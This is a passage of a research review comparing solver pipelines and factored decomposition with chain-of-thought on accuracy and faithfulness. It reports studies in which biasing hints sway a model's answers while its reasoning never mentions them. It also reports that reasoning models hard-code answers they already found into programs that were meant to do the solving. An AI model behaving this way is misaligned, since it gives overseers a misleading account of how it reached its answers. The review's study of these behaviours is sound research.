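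Removing the solver lowered accuracy less on Date Understanding (from 81.6% to 57.9%) and CLUTRR (from 58.9% to 40.9%). It did not lower accuracy on SayCan, probably because each action in a plan can be read off a line of the written steps.

The comments also affected accuracy, even though the solver ignores them. Removing all of them hardly changed accuracy on GSM8K but cut it from 58.9% to 9.3% on CLUTRR. The comments must have helped Codex write the right code, so on some tasks the pipeline's accuracy depended partly on free-form text.

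### Solvers for logic

A Python program usually has to set out the steps of a solution in order. In *SatLM*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) had Codex write only the constraints and left the steps to a theorem prover. For example, if two numbers add up to 3 and differ by 1, the model has to derive a formula for one of them to write an ordinary program. With the prover, it can just write `x + y = 3` and `x - y = 1`.

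Constraints and ordinary programs scored about the same on GSM8K as a whole, at 71.8% and 72.7%. On GSM-SYS, a subset of questions whose human-written solutions use systems of equations, constraints scored 69.4%, ordinary programs 43.4% and chain-of-thought 46.5%. Running code gave no advantage over chain-of-thought when the model still had to do the algebra. These results fit the theoretical prediction that a pipeline gains most when the solver takes over many reasoning steps.

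A prover can also detect when constraints contradict each other or allow several answers, so the pipeline can decline to answer in those cases. A Python interpreter detects only that a program has crashed.

Pan and colleagues extended the approach to five logic datasets. They report that their system, Logic-LM, improved on chain-of-thought with GPT-4 by 10.44% on average. This is an average of relative gains, and the average gain in percentage points is 4.9. Logic-LM's accuracy also includes answers from its chain-of-thought fallback. If those answers count as wrong, the paper's execution rates and accuracies imply that the pipeline averages about 66.7%, about 3 points below the 69.6% for chain-of-thought.

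The average hides large differences between datasets:

- On LogicalDeduction, which mostly asks for the order of a row of objects, every GPT-4 program ran, and accuracy rose from 75.3% to 87.6%.
- On ProofWriter, a set of machine-generated deduction problems, 99% of programs ran and accuracy rose from 68.1% to 79.7%.
- On PrOntoQA, also machine-generated, every program ran but accuracy fell from 98.8% to 83.2%. The whole loss came from programs that ran and gave a wrong answer, so a fallback could not help.

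Pan and colleagues point out that PrOntoQA suits chain-of-thought because a model can reason forward from the known facts one step at a time. GPT-4 was already very good at this, so translation mostly added opportunities for error.

Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *LINC*, ran a similar comparison without a fallback to chain-of-thought. The model translated each problem into first-order logic ten times, a theorem prover evaluated each version, and the majority answer won. The free-form baselines also got ten votes. On FOLIO, the gain shrank as models improved:

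| Model | Free-form | Pipeline | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder+ | 41.8% | 56.0% | −14.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.9% | 62.6% | −7.7 |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 72.5% | +2.8 |

The GPT-4 difference is well within chance (p = 0.58), so it is better described as a tie than a loss. Three models are also weak evidence of a trend, though later re-runs on 2026 models extend it. On ProofWriter, the pipeline with GPT-4 still led chain-of-thought by about 26 points, scoring 98.3%. GPT-4's chain-of-thought accuracy fell on problems that needed longer proofs, while the pipeline's stayed near 100%.

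On FOLIO, the GPT-4 pipeline and chain-of-thought were equally accurate but made different kinds of errors. When the pipeline answered "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for chain-of-thought. But it answered "uncertain" too often, so it correctly identified only 60% of the statements that were true or false, compared with 75% for chain-of-thought.

Olausson and colleagues trace this to information lost in translation. In one case, the model turned the description "Nazi German politician" into a single symbol, so the prover could not prove that the man was German. Omissions like this usually leave the prover unable to prove or disprove the conclusion, and the translations rarely added false information. The pipeline may have been the better choice for users who prefer "uncertain" to a wrong answer.

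### Where chain-of-thought helps

Most of these comparisons used maths or formal logic, where chain-of-thought tends to help more than it does on other tasks. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought and immediate answers from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought added an average of 14.2 points in symbolic reasoning, 12.3 in maths and 6.9 in logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain-of-thought and 56.1% without it.

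They found similar results in their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

Sprague and colleagues then separated planning a solution from executing it. Chain-of-thought mainly helped with execution, but a solver did better at that step. So free-form reasoning helped most on tasks that largely already had a more accurate tool.

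This favors faithful pipelines, since it suggests that free-form reasoning has little to offer on the tasks they cannot handle. StrategyQA is an exception, because chain-of-thought raised Codex's score by 8.6 points there and the pipeline did not raise it. The analysis also covers models that wrote fairly short reasoning when prompted. Its results may not apply to models trained more heavily to reason, which Sprague and colleagues called for.

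### Whether faithfulness was free

Lyu and colleagues concluded that their results showed "a strong synergy between faithfulness and accuracy", because their faithful-by-construction pipeline was more accurate than free-form chain-of-thought on nearly every dataset. Other groups had found similar gains without seeking faithfulness.

The evidence for the claim looked strongest with GPT-4, which Lyu and colleagues tested on the five maths datasets. Average accuracy was 77.1% with chain-of-thought and 91.6% with the pipeline. But their chain-of-thought baseline was remarkably weak. On SVAMP and MultiArith it did worse than GPT-4 answering immediately, which suggests a problem with the prompt or with how the researchers extracted the answers. Chen and colleagues also report GPT-4 results on three of the five datasets, and their baselines are very different:

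| Dataset | Free-form, Lyu and colleagues | Pipeline, Lyu and colleagues | Cost | Free-form, Chen and colleagues | Pipeline, Chen and colleagues | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 64.9% | 95.0% | −30.1 | 92.0% | 97.2% | −5.2 |
| SVAMP | 80.0% | 95.4% | −15.4 | 97.0% | 97.4% | −0.4 |
| AQuA | 75.2% | 73.6% | +1.6 | 72.4% | 84.4% | −12.0 |

The pipelines have similar accuracy on GSM8K and SVAMP, so nearly all the difference between their gains there comes from the baselines. With the stronger baseline, the gain on GSM8K is 5 points instead of 30. Programs are still more accurate in all three of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, so weak baselines better explain why the gains are large than why there are gains at all. On AQuA, both groups also had the language model pick the option closest to the program's result, so the last step there was not faithful by construction.

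The choice of tasks also helped, because maths problems, dates and kinship puzzles have natural formal versions that solvers handle well. Chen and colleagues doubted that programs were the best option for commonsense questions like those in StrategyQA and did not test any. Broadly, in 2023 faithful methods matched or exceeded the accuracy of free-form chain-of-thought on problems that a solver could do much better than the model.

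Even there, the accuracy gain came from the solver, and the guarantee was a side effect. In an appendix experiment, Lyu and colleagues tried to increase faithfulness without adding a better solver. They required the code for each subquestion to use exactly the earlier results listed in its comment, so that people who can't read code could rely on the comments. With 40 votes, this requirement and a check for circular dependencies lowered accuracy by 5.0 points on GSM8K, 5.9 on SVAMP and 3.2 on ASDiv. On all three, the pipeline went from slightly ahead of chain-of-thought to 3 or 4 points behind.

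## Answering subquestions in separate contexts

Solver pipelines can lose accuracy when translating a problem for the solver and regain it when the solver runs. Factored decomposition has no solver, so the model answers every subquestion itself in ordinary language. The design only limits what the model can see at each stage, so any loss of accuracy fairly directly measures the effect of hiding context.

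### The 2023 experiment

Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic compared three ways of reasoning in prose. They illustrate all three with the question of whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch.

- In ordinary chain-of-thought, the model writes that Scooby-Doo weighs about 150 pounds and that a pouch is about the size of a small pillowcase, and concludes that he wouldn't fit.
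- In decomposition within one context, the model writes three subquestions (what kind of animal Scooby-Doo is, how big a Great Dane is and how big a pouch is) and answers them with the original question in view.
- In factored decomposition, the model answers the same three subquestions in three separate contexts.

The factored version has three stages:

1. **Decomposition.** The model reads the question and lists subquestions. Some can refer to the answers of others.
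2. **Isolated answering.** The model answers each subquestion that does not depend on another, in a fresh context. It then inserts these answers into the remaining subquestions, which it can also rewrite or drop. The first two stages alternate until the model signals that it has enough information.
3. **Recomposition.** The model receives the original question again, together with all the subquestions and subanswers, and picks an option.

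The model had the same base as Claude 1.3 and was further trained on human feedback. The researchers drew 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets: StrategyQA, HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). In the table, the model answers immediately in both the "zero-shot" and "few-shot" conditions, but only the few-shot prompt includes solved examples.

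| Dataset | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought | Decomposition, one context | Factored | Cost of factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0% | 77.0% | 87.3% | 86.7% | 83.0% | +4.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 82.0% | 88.0% | 91.0% | 90.3% | 85.7% | +5.3 |
| StrategyQA | 71.0% | 79.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% | 83.0% | +4.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 61.0% | 74.7% | 78.7% | 77.3% | 75.3% | +3.4 |
| Average | 72.8% | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% | +4.2 |

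The accuracy loss was similar on every dataset, and with 300 questions per dataset, the differences could easily be due to chance. On StrategyQA, the loss was less than half the 9.5 points that Lyu and colleagues' solver pipeline lost with Codex.

The 4.2-point loss looks larger when compared with the gains from reasoning. Chain-of-thought gained 13.2 points over zero-shot answers, and factored decomposition kept 9.0 of them, about two thirds. Over few-shot answers, chain-of-thought gained only 6.3 points and factored decomposition kept 2.1, a third. Radhakrishnan and colleagues consider few-shot the more relevant baseline because the reasoning methods also had solved examples. The one-third figure is imprecise because 2.1 points is only 25 questions. On OpenBookQA, factored decomposition did worse than few-shot answers.

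Nearly all of the loss came from separating the contexts. Writing subquestions instead of prose lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, and answering them in isolation lowered it by another 3.8. The comparison is imperfect because the one-context version wrote its subquestions one at a time, while the factored version started with a list. But the researchers saw a failure that only isolation would cause. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that nobody could answer without the original question, got no useful answer, and repeated it without fixing it. In a shared context, a vague subquestion does little harm because the missing details are still there.

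### What the model gained in faithfulness

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested faithfulness in three ways. They cut the reasoning short at each step and checked whether the model already gave its final answer. They planted mistakes, as Lanham and colleagues did, and counted how often the answer changed. Finally, they biased the prompt, either with a remark from the user suggesting a wrong answer or by making "A" the right answer in every solved example. In the samples they checked, the reasoning never mentioned these biases, so any drop in accuracy caused by the biases suggests unfaithful reasoning.

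| Measure | Chain-of-thought | Decomposition, one context | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to truncation (higher is better) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy change when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Accuracy change when the examples always have answer "A" | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

Writing subquestions in one context tripled the effect of planted mistakes, but it barely changed the sensitivity to truncation and made the model more vulnerable to the user's suggestion. Answering each subquestion in a separate context helped with both problems. If a user says that Scooby-Doo would probably fit in a kangaroo's pouch, a model that sees this remark can bias its estimate of the pouch's size, but a model that sees only "How big is an average kangaroo pouch?" can't. A shared context therefore both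 preserves accuracy and weakens faithfulness, because the model can see the whole prompt at every step, including details the subquestion left out and hints that should have no influence.

This also means that which method is more accurate depends on the prompt. Factored decomposition is 4.2 points less accurate than chain-of-thought on the original prompts. Subtracting the drops in the table from the original accuracies leaves chain-of-thought at about 65% and factored decomposition at about 73% when the user suggests a wrong answer, so factored decomposition is then roughly 8 points more accurate.

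These measures are indirect, because a model that is less sure of its answer will also change it more readily, and factored decomposition was less accurate to begin with. Hiding context can also improve a score without making the reasoning more faithful. In another test, users described their own views before asking a related question, and an unbiased model would have disagreed with them about half the time. The model disagreed in 14.7% of cases with factored decomposition and 4.7% with chain-of-thought. Radhakrishnan and colleagues don't count this as a gain in faithfulness, because the subquestions probably just left out the user's views.

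The last step also remains free-form, so the guarantee is only partial. In the Scooby-Doo example, none of the subanswers states that the dog is bigger than the pouch. The model makes that comparison when it picks an option, without writing it down.

### Selection-Inference

An earlier design, *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022), closes this gap by hiding the question from the step that produces the answer. The system alternates between two calls to a language model. The selection call receives the question and a list of given facts, and can only pick facts from the list. The inference call receives only the selected facts and writes a new one, which the system adds to the list.

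Suppose the question is what colour Greg is. The selection call picks "Brian is a lion" and "Brian is white", and the inference call writes that lions are often white. In the next round, the selection call picks that rule and "Greg is a lion", and the inference call writes that Greg is white. This last inference is the answer, and the call that generated it did not have the question in its context.

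A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.8% on ten logic tasks with this method and 41.3% with chain-of-thought. A model 40 times larger reached only 44.0% with chain-of-thought. The scoring probably exaggerates these gains, because an answer had to match the reference text exactly. Without any reasoning, the small model scored 2.9% when it had to write the answer and 57.3% when it only had to rank the options. Much of the low written score therefore came from not using the expected wording, and the chain-of-thought score may be low for the same reason.

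Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, provide a better-matched comparison. They trained 7-billion-parameter models for each stage and added a final stage that decides when to stop and what to answer. As a baseline, they trained a model of the same size to write a whole proof in one pass, with the question in its input, and attached the same final stage. They also ran both versions with a search in which another model scores several candidate steps and keeps the best. EntailmentBank, in the table, consists of school science questions with supporting facts.

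| Task | Whole proof | Isolated steps | Cost | Whole proof, search | Isolated steps, search | Cost, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, all | 79.9% | 78.3% | +1.6 | 85.4% | 88.1% | −2.7 |
| ProofWriter, five-step proofs | 44.6% | 38.4% | +6.2 | 56.8% | 63.4% | −6.6 |
| EntailmentBank, relevant facts only | 78.5% | 72.4% | +6.1 | 82.9% | 83.2% | −0.3 |
| EntailmentBank, with distractors | 60.3% | 55.9% | +4.4 | 76.2% | 72.9% | +3.3 |

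Without search, isolation lowered accuracy on every task, by amounts close to those in the Anthropic experiment. Search raised the accuracy of isolated steps more than that of whole proofs in all four rows, and eliminated the loss from isolation in three. Isolated steps probably improved more because a call without the question in its context is less able to detect an error in an earlier step.

The answer also depended much more on the isolated steps. Creswell and Shanahan removed the facts from the ProofWriter problems, leaving only the rules, which makes a valid proof impossible. The accuracy of a model trained to write a proof and then an answer in one pass fell only from 65.4% to 61.2%, so it had mostly been guessing from the rules. The accuracy of the version with isolated steps fell from 78.3% to 29.5%, mainly because it declined to answer.

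The last stage also loses accuracy. On EntailmentBank, it chooses an answer using only the final inference and the list of options, without the question. Given perfect proofs, it was right 88.8% of the time. The 11-point loss could come from details that the final inference omitted or from a small model matching sentences badly.

### A million isolated steps

Search helped because it could correct one step at a time. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took step-by-step correction much further with a system called MAKER. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Language models that write out the whole solution usually manage five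 or six disks but fail almost completely with more.

MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. GPT-4.1 mini receives a description of the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and writes the next move and the resulting position. MAKER samples answers until one leads every other by three votes. It discards any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these are more often wrong. It completed all the moves without an error.

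If each call is right with probability *p*, a step needs a lead of *k* votes, and the puzzle takes *s* steps, Meyerson and colleagues estimate that

P(no errors) = (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

Suppose *p* is 99.9%. With *k* = 1, which means no voting, the chance of a flawless run is practically zero. That chance rises to 35% with a lead of two votes and 99.9% with a lead of three. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even long tasks need few extra votes per step.

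Several features make this puzzle unusually suitable:

- The researchers supplied the strategy and defined the steps, so the model never had to decompose the problem. In the Anthropic experiment, writing good subquestions was one of the difficulties.
- The strategy, the position and the previous move contain everything that the next move depends on. Hiding the rest of the history discards no relevant information.
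- Each step has one right answer in a fixed format, so a program can count the votes.
- Errors were rare and scattered. In two independent runs on the same 10,000 sampled steps, the model never got the same step wrong twice.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can also solve the puzzle. For anyone who only wants the solution, a solver pipeline would be far cheaper to run. Meyerson and colleagues wanted to test how reliably language models can carry out long instructions. They have begun to let models write the decomposition as well, and report promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

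The assumption that errors are scattered fails on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle that looks easier. Two rows of pieces on a one-dimensional board have to swap places, which takes 168 moves with 12 pieces per side. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave reasoning models the strategy and had them make each move in isolation. OpenAI's o4-mini never finished the 12-piece puzzle with isolated moves, and finished 16% of runs when it voted on each move.

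The errors were concentrated in a few positions where the model was wrong more than half the time, usually because it miscounted a long row of identical pieces, so voting produced the wrong answer. Pushkin and Abbé raised the success rate to 56% by having the model write eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed, starting from the current position or the one before it. This used more than four times as many tokens as voting alone.

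The position on the board already determines the right move, so the isolated calls had all the information they needed. They still did worse than calls that started from an earlier position and reached the same one. Even redundant context can help a model compute the answer, so isolation can lower accuracy in a way that the data-processing inequality doesn't capture. Making each move in an isolated call still generally worked better than writing the whole solution at once. The exception was GPT-5.2, which did better on larger boards when it could make several moves per call.

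### Evidence from reasoning models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the Anthropic experiment that measures both accuracy and faithfulness in reasoning models. The closest accuracy test is *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026), which compares a single context with several multi-call designs, all given the same budget of reasoning tokens, on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. One of the designs resembles factored decomposition: a planner splits the question into roughly independent subtasks, separate calls solve them in parallel, and a last call combines the results. However, Tran and Kiela define this design by how it splits the work, not by what information it withholds from the calls.

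With 500 reasoning tokens, the single context averaged 39.0% and the parallel subtasks 34.2%. The single context scored higher in all eight combinations of model and dataset, by 2.5 to 8.0 points. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and two versions of Gemini 2.5. With only 100 tokens, the subtasks scored 3.2 points higher, but Tran and Kiela note that neither design produces useful reasoning with so few tokens. The average loss of 4.8 points at 500 tokens is close to the 4.2-point loss from 2023, but this may be a coincidence, since the models, questions and designs all differ.

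Newer models might lose less accuracy because they write better subquestions. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-72B, a non-reasoning model, produced usable decompositions in most cases. A decomposition counted as usable if it stayed consistent with the question and kept its sequence of steps. It could meet both criteria and still contain subquestions that make no sense in isolation.

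Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* that isolated subanswers can still depend on things they don't mention. For example, if a subquestion describes two applicants for a nursing job, their gender can affect the subanswer without appearing in it. Their method instead has the model answer the whole question, removes every part of the question that the model's explanation did not credit, and runs the model again on what remains in a fresh context.

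They tested this on questions with a planted hint and measured how well the influence of each part of the prompt correlated with how often the explanations credited it. The correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. The hints pointed to random options, so deleting them should rarely make an answer worse. With ordinary questions, though, the first explanation may leave out an important detail, and the model then has to answer without it.

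## Solver pipelines against stronger models and reasoning models

After 2023, general-purpose models became much better at reasoning in prose. Developers then trained reasoning models, which write long free-form reasoning before they answer. Both changes make it harder for a solver pipeline to beat free-form reasoning, but they could also help the pipeline, because a stronger model should make fewer mistakes when it translates a question into a program.

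*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) compared the two approaches using GPT-4o, a strong general-purpose model from 2024. GPT-4o wrote its programs in Prolog, a logic programming language, or in Python with a library that solves equations or constraints. It could retry up to ten times if the interpreter reported a syntax error. The table shows the best program score on each dataset except GSM8K, where it shows the score from a prompt without a worked example. Adding an example raised that score, but free-form reasoning still scored higher.

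| Dataset | Free-form | Programs | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 94.6% | 87.7% | +6.9 |
| GSM-Reversed (finds a missing number from the answer) | 90.3% | 87.8% | +2.5 |
| GSM-HARD (maths with large numbers) | 69.1% | 78.0% | −8.9 |
| ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles) | 28.2% | 71.7% | −43.5 |
| EntailmentBank (school science) | 81.8% | 27.4% | +54.4 |

Whether faithful-by-construction reasoning lowers or raises accuracy also depends on the model. On GSM8K, programs made GPT-4o less accurate but raised the accuracy of the much smaller CodeLlama-13B from 22.1% to 38.9%. On ZebraLogic, CodeLlama-13B with a solver scored 35.2%, higher than the 28.2% GPT-4o scored in prose.

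A solver seems to help a weak model only if the model can already write the solver's language. He and Wang used a version of CodeLlama specialised in Python, which probably wrote better code than prose. In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen-2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, on a mixture of five reasoning datasets. It scored 60.8% with chain-of-thought and 12.6% with solvers. Across the small models they tested, 60% to 80% of the errors came from invalid formal text.

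None of these models was a reasoning model, so the table captures only the first of the two changes.

### Arithmetic

On GSM8K, GPT-4o scored 87.7% with programs and 94.6% with prose. Chen and colleagues reached 97.2% with programs from the older GPT-4, whose prose scored 92.0%. Most of the reversal therefore comes from GPT-4o's programs being less accurate, not from its prose improving, so the result probably exaggerates how far prose had caught up. GPT-4o's programs were weaker partly because the prompt had no worked example.

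In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) ran a better-matched comparison on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. All methods used the same eight example questions. The test set had 1,000 pairs, each containing a GSM8K question and a version of it from the GSM-Symbolic dataset with different names and numbers.

| Method | Original questions | Changed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 97.9% | 96.6% |
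| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% |
| Code in steps, with each result shown to the model | 96.4% | 95.0% |

A single program lowered Haiku 4.5's accuracy by 0.7 points on the original questions and 1.1 points on the changed ones. In 2022, programs raised Codex's accuracy on GSM8K by 6 to 9 points. Haiku 4.5 rarely makes arithmetic mistakes on such questions, so the interpreter has little to correct.

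Changing the numbers turned 3.1% of questions from right to wrong for single programs and 1.8% for chain-of-thought, although Kutakh had expected programs to handle the change best. The overall difference between the methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). Much of the gap on the changed questions comes from one badly worded problem, which mentions buying "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis" without making clear whether to count the cannolis before or after a purchase. Programs failed on 9 of its 11 variants and chain-of-thought on 2, which accounts for 7 of the 11 questions that separate the two methods.

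GPT-4o's 8.9-point gain on GSM-HARD shows that an interpreter can still help when the numbers are large. On ordinary word problems, though, prose and programs now differ by about a point in accuracy.

### Logic grid puzzles

A ZebraLogic puzzle describes a row of houses and gives clues such as "Peter is directly left of the person who eats spaghetti". The solver must work out the owner, lunch, favourite colour and other features of every house. The puzzles range from two houses with two features to six houses with six features. A puzzle with *h* houses and *f* features has (*h*!)ᶠ possible arrangements.

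He and Wang broke the results down by puzzle size. The table compares GPT-4o's Python programs with the prose reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which then led the public ZebraLogic leaderboard.

| Houses × features | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, free-form | GPT-4o, Python programs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 × 3 | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| 4 × 4 | 10% | 75% |
| 5 × 5 | 0% | 42.5% |
| 6 × 6 | 0% | 12.5% |

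As theory predicts, the pipeline had no advantage on the smallest puzzles and a large advantage on puzzles that need more search. But it failed on most of the largest puzzles, and the solver can contribute to such failures. GPT-4o's Prolog programs solved at least 65% of puzzles at every size up to about 8 million arrangements, and none at sizes with more than 190 million. Translation errors would probably have caused a more gradual decline, so the sudden drop suggests that the programs searched inefficiently and ran out of time.

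Accuracy also depended heavily on the prompt. Without an example, GPT-4o tended to write step-by-step procedures, and its Python programs solved 38.1% of the puzzles. With one example showing each clue as its own constraint, they solved 71.7%. Retries hardly affected the Python results.

*From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) adds a more informative kind of retry. Every Zebra puzzle has exactly one solution, so if the solver finds none or several, the translation must be wrong, and the system sends this information back to the model. This feedback raised accuracy from 82.6% to 84.9% for the original Qwen3-4B and from 53.8% to 65.7% for a version trained to follow instructions.

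Reasoning in prose, the original Qwen3-4B solved 52.7% of the puzzles. It slightly outscored the pipeline on the smallest group, 98.4% to 96.6%, but solved none of the largest group, where the pipeline solved 51.5%. These results don't settle how solvers compare with long reasoning. Skaisgiris and colleagues limited each model call on ZebraLogic to 4,096 tokens. Under that limit, the thinking version of Qwen3-4B solved 27.5% in prose, less than half the score of the instruction-following version, probably because the limit cut off its reasoning.

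*A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) is a fairer test of reasoning models. It compared free-form answers with programs on 100 ZebraLogic puzzles and three planning tasks. On ZebraLogic and two of the planning tasks, models did fairly well when they wrote programs, but usually no better than when they answered in prose. The huge advantage that solvers gave GPT-4o was therefore no longer typical. None of these studies reports free-form ZebraLogic scores for the frontier models of 2026, so it is unclear whether a solver still helps those models on the largest puzzles.

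### Scheduling and trip planning

The three planning tasks come from the NaturalPlan dataset. In one, the model finds a meeting time that fits several calendars. In another, it plans a day of meetings with friends across San Francisco, allowing for travel. In the third, it plans a trip through several European cities using only direct flights, with a set number of days in each city.

Amonkar and colleagues tested four reasoning models (GPT-5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B) and two other models (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B). The programs were either ordinary Python or Python that passed constraints to the Z3 solver. In the planning tasks, the researchers counted any answer that met all the constraints as correct.

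Programs did worse than free-form answers in 12 of the 16 model-task pairings with reasoning models and in 4 of the 8 with the other models. The total is 16 of 24, although the paper's abstract gives 15. Qwen2.5-32B, the weakest model, did better with programs.

These counts treat a tiny loss and a large one alike, and each task has only 100 problems. The set-up also had advantages and disadvantages for the pipeline:

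- The model could revise its program up to five times if the program crashed or found no plan. Free-form reasoning had one attempt.
- Reasoning models usually wrote fewer reasoning tokens before a program than before a free-form answer, so equal token budgets might have narrowed the gap.
- The prompt contained an example of the output format but no example program. A good example program nearly doubled GPT-4o's score on ZebraLogic in He and Wang's experiment, so the results may understate what pipelines can do.

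The results also varied by task. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, programs did worse on trips but better on meetings with friends.

More surprisingly, programs were much less accurate on larger problems, even though extra constraints should in theory add relatively little difficulty for a solver. In 10 of the 12 pairings examined, Python programs with revisions were less than half as accurate on the fifth of problems with the most constraints as on the fifth with the fewest. Free-form accuracy also fell sharply.

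To find out why, Amonkar and colleagues examined 80 examples by hand. Most errors in meaning, including 95% of Qwen3's, came from misstated constraints. One program used 9:16 where the problem gave 9:18, and another treated a start time as an end time. Missing constraints and errors in calling the solver were less common. Each extra constraint gives the model another chance to make such a mistake, and the solver then finds a valid plan for the wrong problem. Revisions fixed most crashes and most failures to find a plan, but a wrong plan did not trigger a revision.

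Ordinary Python did better than Z3 in 15 of the 24 pairings, even though in Python the model also has to write the search. Models have seen far more Python than Z3 code in training, and they often used Z3's functions incorrectly.

### Programs that contain the answer

Reasoning models write long reasoning before a program as well as before an ordinary answer. A model can therefore solve the whole problem in free-form text and then put the solution in the program. Suppose a traveller has 16 days for seven in Bucharest, seven in Lyon and four in Porto, where a day of travel counts for both cities. Direct flights connect only Bucharest with Lyon and Lyon with Porto. A hard-coded program could be:

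```
itinerary = [("Day 1-7", "Bucharest"),
             ("Day 7-13", "Lyon"),
             ("Day 13-16", "Porto")]
print(itinerary)
```

This, like the one-line program `answer = 0.072`, is faithful by construction only in the narrow sense. It contains none of the constraints and does no search, so a reader can't learn from it why the plan works.

Amonkar and colleagues found programs like this from DeepSeek-R1 and warned that such programs remove the benefit of using a solver. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, a follow-up by an overlapping group, measured how common these programs are in 2,000 attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers used another language model to label the reasoning and programs, and checked samples of its labels against reference labels, mostly from people. They could not include closed models such as GPT-5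 and Claude, because those return at most a summary of their reasoning.

The models tried to solve the problem before writing the program in 85% of cases, and they reached a complete answer in 77%. This happened even though the prompt told them to leave the solving to the program. Yet most programs then worked out the answer again from the constraints. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) took some or all of the answer from the reasoning:

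- 47 were hard-coded. GPT-OSS-120B wrote 40 of these, all for the task of meeting friends in San Francisco.
- 88 computed an answer but had some decisions from the reasoning built in.
- 28 searched in an order that led to the answer the model had already found.

Hard-coding is thus rare, but difficult to detect from accuracy alone. The hard-coded programs that could be compared were right in all 26 cases where the model's reasoning had reached the right answer and wrong in all 19 where it had not. Of the 84 programs that searched independently after the reasoning had failed, 32% reached a correct answer. Another 37 printed the same wrong answer as the reasoning, probably because the model had misunderstood the problem before it began reasoning or writing the program.

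Telling the models more firmly not to solve the problem reduced this behaviour by only about a quarter. Hiding the values worked better. The model saw placeholders, and the program received the actual values only when it ran. This removed 97% of the solving with no apparent loss of accuracy. It also strengthens the guarantee, because a model that doesn't know the length of a trip can't write the itinerary into its program.

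With a reasoning model, the pipeline usually includes free-form reasoning, often with a complete solution, before the formal text. If the pipeline still loses accuracy, too little room to work through the problem is unlikely to be the main reason, and errors in the program are a more likely one.

### Formal logic

On the standard logic datasets, solvers had almost no room to improve on the strongest models of 2025. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) gave each method one attempt per question, with no voting or revisions. If the solver could not read the model's formulas, the pipeline picked an answer at random.

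| Model | ProofWriter, free-form | ProofWriter, pipeline | Cost | LogicalDeduction, free-form | LogicalDeduction, pipeline | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.4% | 98.7% | −2.2 | 100.0% | 99.7% | +0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.4% | 98.7% | −0.3 | 99.7% | 98.7% | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.9% | 98.6% | −1.7 | 100.0% | 99.3% | +0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 98.6% | 98.7% | −0.1 | 100.0% | 99.6% | +0.4 |

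On PrOntoQA, both methods scored 100% with every model. Two years earlier, Logic-LM had raised GPT-4's accuracy by about 12 points on both datasets in the table.

ProofWriter and PrOntoQA problems need at most five steps in these tests, so Wang and colleagues generated problems with minimum step counts from 1 to 17. Free-form reasoning and the pipeline were nearly equal up to 5 steps. The pipeline then led by about 5 points at 6 to 9 steps, 8 points at 10 to 13, and 14 points at 14 to 17. This fits the prediction that free-form reasoning would catch up on small problems first.

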